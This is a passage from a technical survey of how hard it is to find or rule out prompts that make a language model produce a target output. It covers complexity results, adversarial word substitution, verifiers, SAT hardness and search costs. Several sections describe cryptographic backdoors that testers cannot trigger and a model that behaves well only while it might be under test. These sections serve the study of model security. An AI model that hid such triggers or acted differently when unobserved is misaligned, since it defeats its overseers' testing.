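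Certifying that no choice of node tokens produces the target is coNP-complete for these models. They have no feed-forward or normalisation layers, a fixed vocabulary, and numbers whose length grows logarithmically with the number of nodes, $n$. The margin is greater than $1/(4000\,n(n-1))$, which is about $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$ for 100 nodes and falls by a factor of about four when the number of nodes doubles.

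The network of links is written into the weights, so the result applies to the model-as-input problem, and Feng and Stiller note that it does not establish hardness for one fixed pretrained model. However, for a given number of nodes, all the models can share the same base weights and differ only by a rank-two change to one matrix and a rank-one change to another. Low-rank fine-tuning, a common way of adapting a model with little compute, makes changes of this form, but Feng and Stiller write theirs by hand and do not show that training would produce them.

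The problem can be hard even when the first layer sees only part of the text. In Proposition 7, that layer has a window of width $R$. Under the exponential-time hypothesis, which holds that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, no algorithm can certify all such models in time $2^{o(R)}$ times a polynomial. The exponent must therefore grow at least in proportion to $R$, so the method for local layers cannot be improved much. The difficulty here depends on how much of the text a vector reflects before the final average, rather than on the number of layers as such.

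### Word substitution and diminishing returns

Before large language models became common, researchers studied a similar search on text classifiers. The attacker tries to make the classifier assign a particular wrong label by replacing at most $m$ words of an existing text with synonyms.

*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proved this NP-hard by a reduction from subset sum. Each word stands for a number from the list, its replacement stands for 0, and the classifier's score rises as the sum gets closer to the required total. (The printed formula is missing a minus sign, so it maximises the distance to the total when the argument needs to minimise it.) As with the third output token above, the hardness comes from numbers with many digits.

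They also describe two assumptions that make the search easier. The first is that the classifier is close to linear around the original text. Each replacement then has a separate effect, which the attacker reads from the gradient, picking the $m$ largest. This is fast but inaccurate, because the vectors of two synonyms can be far apart. On a convolutional classifier for Yelp reviews, with 20% of the words open to replacement, choosing by gradient alone succeeded in 9.1% of cases. A greedy search that tested each replacement on the model succeeded in 45.0%, and a greedy search guided by gradients succeeded in 55.9%.

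The other assumption concerns the best score $F(X)$ that the attacker can reach by changing only the words in a set of positions $X$. This function is monotone if adding positions to the set never lowers it, which is automatically true here because the attacker can leave the extra words unchanged. It is submodular if it has diminishing returns. In symbols, whenever $X$ is contained in $Y$ and $e$ is a position outside both,

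$$F(X \cup \{e\}) - F(X) \;\geq\; F(Y \cup \{e\}) - F(Y)$$

For a monotone submodular function with nonnegative values, a greedy search that always adds the position with the largest gain reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score.

Greedy search can be guaranteed to reach a certain share of the best score and still fail to find a text that changes the label. Suppose a classifier has six detectors, each of which adds 1 to the score if any word triggers it. The attacker may make two of three possible replacements, which trigger detectors 1–3, 4–6 and 2–5 respectively. Greedy search picks the third replacement first because it triggers the most detectors. Either of the others then adds only one more, for a total of 5, but those two together would have scored 6. If the label changes only at a score of 6, greedy search fails despite reaching 83% of the best score.

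The guarantee also doesn't cover the work of computing $F(X)$. This requires finding the best combination of replacements for the positions in $X$, which can itself be a large search.

Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two simplified networks. One is a convolutional network much like the detectors in the example. Its windows do not overlap, its output layer has no negative weights, and the attacker can only make replacements that never lower a detector's response. The other is a recurrent network whose entire memory is a single number. The recurrent network they attacked in their experiments had 512 hidden units, so the theorem does not cover it.

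Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, tested the assumption on BERT, a transformer encoder, after training it to classify film reviews. They treated each replacement word as a separate item, so that evaluating a set of items takes only one run of the model. In their example, the attacker wants the label "negative" and can substitute "cinema" for one word and "get" for another:

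| Replacements | Probability of "negative" |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.00002432 |
| "get" | 0.00002724 |
| "cinema" | 0.00002664 |
| "cinema" and "get" | 0.00003141 |

Substituting "get" raises the probability by 0.00000292 in the original text but by 0.00000477 once "cinema" is in place. The second gain is 63% larger, so the function isn't submodular. "Get" multiplies the probability by 1.12 in the original text and by 1.18 after "cinema", so the softmax alone doesn't explain the larger gain. The softmax can produce growing returns at very small probabilities even if each replacement adds a fixed amount to the logit, but each replacement would then multiply the probability by a nearly constant factor. This single example, with its tiny probabilities, doesn't show how often or how badly the submodularity assumption fails.

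Liu and colleagues replaced greedy search with a local search that can also undo or swap earlier replacements, and it succeeded more often than greedy search in their experiments. The search stops when no single change improves the score. If the function is submodular and at least one word has more than two candidate replacements, the final score is at least half the optimum. For other functions, the guarantee weakens as the function gets further from submodular, and it provides no useful bound if the correction term for that distance is as large as the best score.

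### Verifiers that may leave a case undecided

Certification is coNP-complete in general, so unless P = NP, no fast verifier can decide every case. A fast verifier can still be sound, certifying only safe models, if it is allowed to be incomplete and leave some safe models uncertified.

The usual method starts with a range of permitted inputs and computes, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain the outputs. If the worst output in that range is acceptable, the model is safe for all the permitted inputs. If not, some permitted input may produce an unacceptable output, or the result may be a false alarm because the computed range is too wide.

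Attention makes the ranges wide because its scores come from multiplying pairs of numbers that both vary. If $q$ and $k$ each lie between 0 and 2, then $qk$ is at most $2q$ and also at most $2k$. Which bound is tighter depends on the values. At $q = 2$ and $k = 0$, the product is 0, and the bound $2k$ is 0 but $2q$ is 4. At $q = 0$ and $k = 2$, the product is again 0, but now $2q$ is 0 and $2k$ is 4. Keeping both bounds for every product would make the calculation grow exponentially from layer to layer.

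*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses a mixture, which in this example is $(1-\alpha) \cdot 2q + \alpha \cdot 2k$ and is a valid bound for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The paper's tool, BuFFeT, adjusts $\alpha$ separately for each product, using the same kind of optimiser that trains neural networks, until it can certify the model or runs out of steps.

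BuFFeT was tested on 1,400 verification tasks with ten sentiment classifiers. Eight were encoders with one to six layers and 512-dimensional vectors, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact encoder with four layers. In each task, the verifier looked for the largest distance that one word's vector could move without changing the classification. For six-layer models, BuFFeT certified distances up to 3.6 times as large as the previous method did. The improvement was much smaller for one-layer models, where errors build up over fewer layers.

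These perturbations are continuous, so the word's vector can move to any point within the distance, even if no word exists there. If all of a word's synonyms lie within the certified distance, replacing that one word with a synonym cannot change the classification. But certification may fail because of a vector that no text can produce. The transformer built from 3-SAT clauses is an extreme case, because vectors halfway between A and B produce the target even when no real prompt does. A verifier that allows all vectors between A and B could therefore never certify this model, however precise its bounds were.

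Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, work on another source of false alarms, the softmax that turns attention scores into weights. Given a range for each score, they find the exact minimum of the weighted average with algebra similar to Feng and Stiller's one-head case. Suppose three positions have values 1, 2 and 5, and each unnormalised weight can be anything from 1 to 2. At the minimum, every weight can be at one end of its range, which leaves eight combinations. Moreover, the large weights must go to the smallest values, so only four combinations need checking:

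| Weights | Average |
| --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.67 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 2.25 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 2.20 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2.67 |

For $K$ positions, there are $K + 1$ combinations to check instead of $2^K$. No method that uses only the separate ranges can give a tighter bound. The bound may still be loose, because the scores all depend on the same input and may never reach these extremes together.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi evaluated the method on image classifiers with a single attention block, where the perturbation can change the brightness of every pixel by up to a set limit. For a model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, with a limit of 0.03, the certified share of correctly classified images rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits, it rose from 0.1% to 1.2%. They also compared the method with a slower verifier that repeatedly splits the input region into smaller pieces. On one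 set of attention blocks with four positions, the slower verifier certified 50.0% of cases with a limit of ten minutes per case, while their method certified 62.5% in less than a tenth of a second per case.

For large language models, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi point to methods that certify a filter around the model, give statistical guarantees for prompts drawn from a distribution, or enforce explicit rules while the system runs. None of these methods bounds the network's own output over every permitted prompt.

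## Why worst-case hardness does not settle typical difficulty

Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for the prompt existence problem fails on some models. The NP-hardness proofs don't show how common those models are, so they are consistent with an algorithm that fails on one model in a billion and works on all the others.

A single instance can't be hard in this sense. Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026) point out in *Hard Instances on Demand* that for any one instance there is an algorithm that stores the answer and returns it immediately. "Hard" can therefore describe an infinite family of instances, or the time a particular program needs to solve a single instance. Calling instances *typically* hard also requires a distribution, which gives each instance a probability.

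### Five possible worlds

Impagliazzo, in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, tells the story of a teacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss with a problem that Gauss can't solve. Grouse has to present the answer afterwards. Whether he can succeed depends on which of these statements are true:

- Some instances are hard.
- A fast program can generate instances that are mostly hard.
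- A fast program can generate hard instances together with their solutions.

NP-hardness shows only that some instances are hard, and only if P ≠ NP. Grouse and a developer who wants to hide a working prompt in a model both need hard instances that have solutions. One-way functions provide such instances. A function $f$ is one-way if $f(x)$ is fast to compute, but no fast algorithm given $f(x)$ for a random $x$ has more than a tiny chance of finding an input that $f$ maps to that value. Grouse picks a random $x$, computes $y = f(x)$, and asks Gauss for an input that gives $y$.

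Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so Impagliazzo describes several worlds that are consistent with current knowledge. The right-hand column applies them to prompts:

| World | What holds there | Prompt search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmica | P = NP | Easy for every model |
| Heuristica | NP has hard instances, but is easy on average for every distribution that a fast program can sample | Hard models exist, but producing one is itself hard |
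| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | Somebody can produce hard models, but doesn't know a working prompt either |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist | Somebody can build a model and keep a working prompt secret |

The fifth world, Cryptomania, adds public-key encryption, which makes no difference here.

*Average-Case Complexity*, a survey by Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), explains how little is known about the links between worst-case hardness, average-case hardness and one-way functions. If one-way functions exist, some problems in NP are hard on average, and if such problems exist, P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved the converse of either implication. The obvious way to show that worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness would be a reduction that turns any 3-SAT formula into a batch of random-looking instances, so that an algorithm for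 typical instances would also solve the formula. Bogdanov and Trevisan proved that no such reduction can choose the whole batch in advance unless a variant of NP = coNP holds. In 1996, Miklós Ajtai found a reduction of this kind for problems about short vectors in lattices, but those problems are not known to be NP-complete.

A problem can be NP-hard even if its typical instances are easy. Bogdanov and Trevisan cite a 1979 result by Abraham Lempel on an encryption scheme that is NP-hard to break in the worst case but easy to break on average.

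If any problem in NP is hard on average for a distribution that a fast program can sample, then every NP-hard problem, including the prompt existence problem, is hard on average for some such distribution. But that distribution may be very unnatural. One would sample from it by drawing random instances of the problem already known to be hard on average and translating each into a transformer, so the result doesn't show that the prompt existence problem is hard for trained models.

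A training run is also a program that draws random numbers and outputs a model. So if the real world is Heuristica, prompt search would be easy for most trained models, even though P ≠ NP. But Impagliazzo points out that, for problems in general, the time needed to solve an instance may grow with the time taken to produce it. Training a large model takes months on thousands of chips, so a search could count as fast in Heuristica and still take far too long for a tester.

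### What counts as easy on average

Average running time is an inconsistent measure of typical difficulty because it can depend heavily on the type of machine. Suppose an algorithm takes $n^2$ steps on every input of $n$ bits except one, on which it takes $2^n$. There are $2^n$ inputs, so the exception adds only about one step to the average. On a machine that needs the square of the number of steps, the exceptional input takes $4^n$ steps and adds $2^n$ to the average. For $n = 30$, the average rises from about 900 steps to over a billion, although the algorithm is still fast on all inputs but one.

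Leonid Levin's definition avoids this problem by requiring long running times to be rare. An algorithm is fast on average if, for some constant $c > 0$, the probability that it takes more than $T$ steps is at most a polynomial in $n$ divided by $T^c$. The example meets this condition on both machines, with $c = 1$ on one and $c = 1/2$ on the other.

For security, a problem has to be hard on nearly all instances. As Adi Shamir observed in 1979, an encryption system is not secure if attackers can quickly break the easiest 1% of keys. Likewise, a developer who relies on harmful prompts being hard to find has little protection if the search is hard for only 99% of models or targets. The definition of a one-way function is strict enough because it requires a fast algorithm's chance of success to be below any inverse polynomial, such as $1/n^{10}$, once the input length $n$ is large enough.

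### Industrial formulas and random formulas

In SAT, typical difficulty can depend heavily on where the instances come from. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) reports that SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables from hardware verification, software analysis and planning. Most of these solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). They assign a value to a variable, work out what follows, and, when they reach a contradiction, add a clause that rules out the combination of assignments that caused it.

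Some industrial formulas remain hard. In *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied 766 families of hardware-checking formulas from a single benchmark suite. The formulas in each family concern one system and cover between 1 and 100 steps of its operation. As the number of steps increased, solving time grew linearly in 333 families, faster than linearly but polynomially in 268, and exponentially in 148, about a fifth of the total. The other 17 fitted none of these patterns.

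Zhang and colleagues found that these groups differed in whether the solver could work through a formula piece by piece, carrying only a short summary from one piece to the next. Shuffling a formula from a linear family made these summaries larger and slowed the solver down. They found no obvious difference in the formulas' appearance, and the groups could not be separated by the ratio of clauses to variables or by two common measures of how tightly the variables are connected.

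For random 3-SAT, by contrast, the ratio of clauses to variables matters a great deal. Each clause takes three random variables and negates each with probability 1/2, so it excludes one assignment in eight. With $N$ variables and $M$ clauses, the average number of satisfying assignments is

$$2^N \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^M$$

This falls below 1 when $M/N$ exceeds about 5.19, so nearly all large formulas above that ratio are unsatisfiable. The change comes earlier, at about 4.26, because a few formulas with huge numbers of solutions raise the average. *Targeting Clause Type Distributions* (Schwardt and Budich, 2026) gives 4.262, a value that rests on experiments and methods from statistical physics. In 2008, Bogdanov and Trevisan put the proven range at 3.51 to 4.51.

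Random formulas are hardest for solvers near this ratio. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026), the median number of guesses a CDCL solver needed on random 75-variable formulas peaked near 4.26. Formulas with far fewer clauses have many solutions, and those with far more lead to contradictions sooner. *Advancing Stochastic 3-SAT Solvers by Dissipating Oversatisfied Constraints* (2025) reports that even Kissat, which won all the main tracks of the 2024 SAT competition, has difficulty solving critically hard random formulas far smaller than the industrial ones it can solve.

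### Formulas with a hidden solution

Being near the critical ratio doesn't by itself make a satisfiable formula hard. Schwardt and Budich note that a method called survey propagation can solve formulas close to this ratio with more than 100,000 variables. The hardest satisfiable formulas they know of are ones where somebody has hidden a solution.

The simplest way to hide a satisfying assignment in a random formula is to choose the assignment first, draw random clauses, and discard every clause it violates. Of the eight ways to negate the three variables in a clause, seven remain. Those seven contain 21 literals, and the hidden assignment makes 12 of them true. A variable that is true in the assignment therefore appears without negation about 57% of the time, so counting how often it appears with and without negation gives a hint about its value.

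To remove the clue, one can choose the clauses so that the hidden assignment makes exactly half of all literals true. For example, 70% of the clauses can have one true literal, 10% two and 20% three. Schwardt and Budich tested such formulas with five clauses per variable. They used WalkSAT, a standard method that repeatedly picks a violated clause and flips one of its variables. In large regions around these mixtures, it solved none of 100 formulas with 1,000 variables, despite 100 attempts at each formula.

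A generator of this kind would give Grouse the hard problem and the answer he needs. But the only evidence that these formulas are hard is that known methods fail on them, and that evidence can weaken quickly. Earlier methods reached about 500 variables in the hardest region. Schwardt and Budich's new algorithm reaches about 1,500, though it still seems to need exponential time there.

A stronger result is known for proving that typical formulas are unsatisfiable, as nearly all random formulas are well above the threshold. Bogdanov and Trevisan cite a theorem by Eli Ben-Sasson and Avi Wigderson about resolution, a proof system that derives new clauses from pairs of old ones. At any fixed ratio above the threshold, the shortest resolution proof for most formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables. CDCL solvers construct resolution proofs, so they must take exponential time on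 these formulas, whether or not P equals NP.

Results on random 3-SAT carry over to prompts through the small transformer built from 3-SAT clauses. If its clauses are random, with ten per variable, almost certainly no prompt produces the target, but a CDCL solver would need exponential time to prove this. Other kinds of algorithm might be faster.

Random samples can also make a problem look easier than it is. Fravel and colleagues used an optimiser to search for 3-SAT formulas with 200 variables and up to 1,000 clauses that would slow down three solvers at once. The fastest of the three took 26 times as long on the hardest formula the optimiser found as on the hardest formula in a random sample of the same size. The optimiser's formula was also harder than 78% of the 498 SAT competition formulas of similar size. The optimiser used only running times to guide its search, but it converged on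 a ratio of clauses to variables near the threshold.

### Building a tokeniser

Language-model developers already routinely face an NP-hard problem when they choose the vocabulary of a tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. One common goal is to split a dataset into as few tokens as possible, using a vocabulary of the single characters and $K$ additional entries.

Byte-pair encoding, a standard method, repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens. For the words "low", "lower" and "lowest", with $K = 2$, it can merge "l" and "o", then "lo" and "w", which reduces the 14 characters to 8 tokens. A designer who could add any two strings as tokens could choose "lower" and "lowest" and need only 5.

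In *Tokenisation is not in APX*, Kastreva, Whittington and colleagues (2026) prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a token count within any constant factor of the minimum. This holds even for text with only two different characters. One of their proofs starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether all the words in a list can be built from at most $K$ pieces. For example, AB, ABAB and CAB need only the two pieces AB and C. The proof replaces each letter with a long binary code made of many distinct blocks. If $K$ pieces are enough, the dataset needs few tokens. Otherwise the tokeniser has to cut through many blocks, and their number can be made an arbitrarily large multiple of the small token count.

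Kastreva and colleagues cite a result that, in practice, tokenisers come within about 1% of the best possible compression on natural language. They write that their own theorems have little bearing on natural text, because the proofs rely on carefully constructed datasets.

The difficulty also depends on how one measures success. In *How Hard Is Tokenisation?*, Ion, Mateiu and colleagues (2026) independently prove a similar hardness result for tokenisers whose entries can be any strings. But they also show that, for a fixed alphabet, a polynomial-time algorithm can get within any chosen percentage of the largest possible *saving*, the number of characters minus the number of tokens.

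The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose the best vocabulary covers a million characters with 10 tokens. An algorithm that achieves 99% of the saving leaves about 10,000 tokens, a thousand times the minimum. If the best vocabulary needs 250,000 tokens, or one for every four characters, 99% of the saving leaves 257,500, only 3% above the minimum. The first case occurs in constructed datasets, while ordinary text is much closer to the second.

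A tokeniser that uses 3% more tokens than the optimum still works, so its designer does not need the optimum. Similarly, someone who wants a prompt that improves a model's answers often does not need the best one. But a security tester who wants to rule out every prompt that causes a leak cannot settle for an approximate solution.

### A prompt behind a one-way function

If one-way functions exist, a developer can build a model for which prompt search is hard. The model applies a one-way function $f$ to the prompt and produces the target output only if the result equals a stored value $y$. Finding a working prompt then means inverting $f$. A feed-forward network can do this computation because ReLU units can imitate logic gates. For inputs of 0 or 1, for example, $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ computes "a and b", and $1-a$ computes "not a".

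The one-way function is essential if testers can read the weights. With it, the weights contain only $y$. If the model instead stored the secret prompt and compared it with the user's prompt, testers could read the secret from the weights.

The secret can be short if the function has no weakness that allows a faster attack than trying every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $2 \times 10^{42}$ prompts of nine tokens. At a trillion guesses per second, trying them all would take more than $10^{22}$ years.

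Even deciding whether a working prompt exists can be hard for such models. One-way functions can be used to build pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string into a longer one that no fast test can distinguish from a truly random string. Suppose the model accepts a 128-bit prompt if the generator turns it into the stored 256-bit value. A working prompt exists if the developer ran the generator to get that value, but if the developer tossed 256 coins instead, the chance that any prompt works is at most $2^{-128}$. A fast method that could reliably distinguish these two models would break the generator.

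In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) used cryptographic techniques to put backdoors into transformers. They report that defenders cannot trigger these backdoors even with full access to the weights.

### The factoring argument

Writers on AI alignment use factoring to make a related argument. In their example, a model behaves well unless the prompt contains two factors of a certain large number. The model can check the factors with one multiplication, such as 89 times 97 for the number 8,633. If the number is a 600-digit product of two large primes, testers who can't factor it can't write the prompt that triggers the bad behaviour, so the model passes every test they can devise.

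The concern extends to backdoors that nobody planted. A capable model with aims of its own might behave well as long as it could be in a test. Its testers can't produce the factors, so a prompt containing them would be evidence that the model is no longer being tested.

One reply is that testers don't need the prompt. The model must contain a signal that records whether the factors match, so testers can set that signal to "match" by hand and see what the model does. This is easy in a network whose construction they know, but in a trained model they would first have to find the signal, which may be spread over many units.

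Another reply is that users and attackers can't factor the number either, so the bad behaviour may never occur. This is less reassuring if the person who chose the number knows its factors, or if somebody publishes them after the model is in use.

Another objection is that training might not produce such a check. Training changes the weights in response to the model's outputs on its training data. If the factors never appear in that data, the check never affects an output, so training does not favor building it. But for the same reason, training on ordinary data does little to remove a check that is already there. The objection is therefore strongest against accidental triggers and does not apply when a developer writes the weights directly.

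### Random and trained networks

Networks with random weights offer a way to study typical difficulty because nobody designed them. Their output is easy to change when the inputs are continuous. An example is a linear function of 10,000 numbers, with weights drawn from a standard normal distribution and an input in which each number is 1 or −1. The output is typically around 100 in size, and so is the length of the weight vector. Moving the input a distance of about 1 along the weight vector, in the direction that shrinks the output, therefore brings the output to zero, and a slightly longer step reverses its sign. The input vector has length 100, so this is a change of about 1%.

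Peter Bartlett, Sébastien Bubeck and Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri proved in 2021 that small changes of this kind also exist for random ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers and a wide range of layer sizes. The changes exist because these networks are almost linear around a typical input.

These theorems don't transfer directly to prompts. The step in the example changes each number by about 0.01, and a vector that close to a token's vector usually doesn't belong to any token. But restricting the search to discrete choices doesn't by itself make it hard. If the numbers in the example have to remain 1 or −1, the searcher can typically reverse the sign by flipping fewer than 20 of the 10,000, choosing those with the largest weights.

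The search becomes harder when the effect of one token depends on the others, as in the small transformer built from 3-SAT clauses. If the 3-SAT formula is random and its ratio of clauses to variables is near the critical value, finding a soft prompt is still trivial, but finding a prompt made of tokens requires solving random 3-SAT.

A search can also be easy because many prompts work. If one prompt in a thousand produces the target, a thousand random attempts give a 63% chance of success, however complicated the model is. Prompt search is hard only if working prompts are rare and nothing in the model's behaviour or weights helps the searcher find them.

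Two observations suggest that trained models give such guidance. Training finds weights by following gradients and usually produces behaviours from examples, so a search can sensibly start with prompts that resemble those examples. The industrial SAT families also show that instances nobody designed to be hard often have structure that solvers can exploit.

However, about a fifth of the same families scaled exponentially, and nothing in their appearance showed which ones would. Training also covers only a tiny share of all possible prompts, and nothing guarantees that the model's behaviour on the rest will be easy to predict or search. If training leaves a few targets whose working prompts are very hard to find, testers cannot tell from a failed search whether such a prompt exists. They could plant triggers and count how many a search recovers, but this would measure its success only on planted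 triggers, which may be easier or harder to find than those left by training.

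## A fixed model with a real vocabulary and context window

The main objection to applying these theorems to a deployed model is that the model is finite. Its weights and vocabulary are fixed, and its context window, the longest text it can process at once, limits the length of the prompt. There are therefore finitely many prompts and targets. In principle, one could run the model on every prompt and record in a table, for each target, whether some prompt reaches the required probability. Each existence question would then take a single lookup.

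Polynomial and exponential time describe how work grows as instances grow without limit, but a single model has a largest instance. The proof by Yu and colleagues doesn't cover a single fixed model because it builds a new model for each formula, with larger models for larger formulas.

In principle, a finite lookup table could solve the problem for a fixed model with a fixed vocabulary and context window, but the table would be enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would need $10^{50}$ entries for the ten-token targets alone. Every cipher in use also has finitely many keys, and that does not make it easy to break. Choosing ten tokens from this vocabulary amounts to choosing about 166 bits, which is more than the 128 bits in a typical cipher key.

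The relevant measure of hardness for a finite model is the number of steps or queries a search needs. Feng and Stiller note that a security claim based on this measure has to state the attacker's budget, access to the model and what counts as success. Their theorems do not establish security in this sense.

### One set of weights for every formula

Corollary 1 of Feng and Stiller removes one weakness of the earlier hardness proofs by putting the formula in the text instead of the weights. It describes a single transformer, with fixed weights and a fixed vocabulary, for which the prompt existence problem is still NP-complete.

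As in the earlier fixed model with nucleus sampling, the instance supplies the start of the prompt, which here is a formula. The searcher chooses only the binary digits that follow, one for each variable. The model evaluates the formula with these digits and finishes with a "leak" token if it is true and a "safe" token if it is false. For the earlier three-clause formula, the digits 110 (AAB in the old notation) lead to "leak" and 101 (ABA) to "safe". A new formula changes the start of the prompt but not the model.

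A network with a fixed number of layers can evaluate formulas of any size if it writes down its work. The proof starts from an ordinary checking program in the form of a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on tapes, one cell at a time. Feng and Stiller then use a 2024 construction by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal in which each generated token records one step of the machine: its new internal state, the symbols it writes, and the direction in which it moves along each tape. To generate the next token, the transformer reconstructs the machine's situation from the text so far:

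- The latest token contains the machine's current state.
- The machine's location on a tape is the sum of its moves. An attention head that weights all earlier positions equally computes the average move, which is the location divided by the number of those positions. After the moves right, right, left and right, for example, the average is 1/2 and the machine is at cell 2.
- The symbol in that cell is the last one written there. Another attention head finds the most recent token that wrote to the cell. If there is none, the cell is blank.
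- A feed-forward layer looks up what the machine does in this state with these symbols, and this determines the next token.

Feng and Stiller correct two details of the printed construction, one of which would have assigned each written symbol to a neighbouring cell. They also supply values for the first position, which the construction leaves unspecified.

The checking program runs in polynomial time, so the model's output has polynomial length and a working string of digits is a short witness. A fast method for finding working digits for this one model would solve satisfiability for every formula.

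The formula, the number of free digits and the length of the output must all be able to grow, and the arithmetic must use more bits per number for longer texts. If the same transformer had a window of 100,000 tokens, its existence problem could also be answered from a finite table. Corollary 1 shows that the hardness doesn't depend on tailoring the weights to each formula, but it doesn't answer the objection that real models are finite.

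### Who writes the prompt

The result also holds only if the searcher must keep the given formula. A searcher who could write the whole prompt would pick a formula with a single variable, set that variable to true and get the "leak" token. Corollary 1 therefore fits cases where someone else has written the start of the prompt, such as a developer's instructions or a long document, and an attacker adds the end.

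With a small change, the problem stays hard even if the searcher also chooses the formula. When the assignment satisfies the formula, the machine prints the formula instead of "leak", and the target is any output whose final answer is a particular formula. To get that answer, the prompt must contain that formula and an assignment that satisfies it. The target now specifies the instance, while the model stays the same. Feng and Stiller do not state this variant, but it follows from the same simulation. It requires that prompts exclude the tokens that record the machine's steps, since a searcher could otherwise fake part of the calculation.

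### Why a trained model may behave differently

Feng and Stiller write that it "remains unestablished" whether pretrained models can realise their fixed constructions. One obstacle is that their transformer uses hard attention, which can pick out one symbol in a text of any length.

A fixed softmax transformer of the kind Yu and colleagues define cannot do this reliably at every length. They prove that replacing a short passage in the middle of a text with another of the same length changes the next token's logits by an amount that shrinks to zero as the text on both sides grows. In a long enough formula, changing one variable would hardly affect the model's next-token probabilities, even where the correct next step depends on that variable. But within a limited window, large attention scores can still single out one position.

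A developer could also instruct a trained model to check an assignment against a formula and to write a certain word only if the assignment makes the formula true. If the model did this without error, finding an assignment that triggers the word would be as hard as satisfiability.

But the model's errors can make the search easier. If the model wrongly writes the word for one assignment in a thousand, an attacker who only wants the word can get it by trying about a thousand random assignments, even if the formula is unsatisfiable.

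### How far exhaustive search gets

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which is about the size current models use, and a tester can evaluate 1,000 prompts per second, or a million per second with a thousand times the hardware.

| Prompt length | Number of prompts | Time at 1,000 per second | Time at 1,000,000 per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $10^5$ | 100 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
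| 2 | $10^{10}$ | 116 days | 2.8 hours |
| 3 | $10^{15}$ | 32,000 years | 32 years |
| 10 | $10^{50}$ | $3 \times 10^{39}$ years | $3 \times 10^{36}$ years |

Each extra token multiplies the search time by 100,000, so a thousandfold increase in hardware isn't enough to search prompts one token longer in the same time. Including all shorter prompts adds about 0.001% to the total. A full window of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500{,}000}$ prompts.

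A search limited to edits of an existing prompt has fewer candidates to test. Feng and Stiller point out that, for any fixed number of edits, the number of edited prompts is polynomial in the prompt's length. Replacing one token in a 1,000-token prompt gives about $10^8$ variants, which take 28 hours to test at the slower rate. Replacing two gives about $5 \times 10^{15}$ variants, which take 160,000 years. The polynomial bound is therefore of little practical use beyond one edit, unless the tester also limits which replacement tokens to try.

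A tester can also choose a small set of prompts from the start. In one experiment, Feng and Stiller built prompts from four parts with eight options each, which gives 4,096 prompts for each secret. They ran the models on all of them, so the complete table exists for this set, but it doesn't cover any other prompts.

### The share of prompts that work

If a share $q$ of prompts produces the target, random sampling needs $1/q$ tries on average, regardless of the prompt's length. These three conditions on a ten-token prompt all leave $10^{50}$ candidates:

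| The model produces the target if | Share of prompts | Average number of tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One particular token appears anywhere | about $10^{-4}$ | about 10,000 |
| The last two tokens are a particular pair | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{10}$ |
| All ten tokens are exactly right | $10^{-50}$ | $10^{50}$ |

At 1,000 prompts per second, the first search takes about ten seconds and the second about four months. (The second takes as long as trying all two-token prompts because sampling with repetition is no faster than going through the list once.)

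The third is hopeless only if a nearly correct prompt makes the target no more likely than any other wrong prompt does. If each correct token raises the target's probability, the searcher can find the tokens one position at a time, which takes at most $10 \times 100{,}000$ tries, or 17 minutes.

In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate a similar contrast for a search over outputs. Their model writes $D$ random binary digits, and only all zeros is acceptable. Generating complete outputs until one is acceptable takes $2^D D$ calls to the model on average, at one call per digit. If a checker tests after every digit whether the text can still become acceptable, $2D$ calls are enough. For 20 digits, that is 40 calls instead of about 21 million.

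The same kind of checker would make prompt search easy, since it would allow the token-by-token method from the first section. But it would have to decide whether a partial prompt can be extended to one that works, which is the existence problem.

Even without such a checker, working prompts can be extremely rare but still easy to find. For example, if the target is a random sequence of ten tokens and the model repeats text on request, almost no random prompt produces the target, but anyone can write one that does by asking the model to repeat those tokens.

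A failed random search gives an upper limit on $q$. For their set of 4,096 prompts, Feng and Stiller calculate that if 256 different prompts chosen at random produce no leak, up to 46 prompts in the set could still leak, at 95% confidence. If only one prompt leaks, a tester who picks different prompts at random has to check 3,892 for a 95% chance of finding it.

### How much a better algorithm could save

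NP-hardness does not rule out algorithms that take exponential time but are much faster than exhaustive search. An algorithm that took $|V|^{n/2}$ steps for prompts of $n$ tokens would handle six-token prompts in the time exhaustive search takes for three-token prompts.

The strong exponential-time hypothesis rules out savings of this kind for satisfiability. In $k$-SAT, every clause has at most $k$ literals. The hypothesis states that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a clause length $k$ for which no algorithm solves all $k$-SAT formulas with $N$ variables in $2^{(1-\varepsilon)N}$ steps, ignoring polynomial factors. It has to allow long clauses because known algorithms solve 3-SAT in far fewer than $2^N$ steps. The hypothesis is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and researchers are less confident in it.

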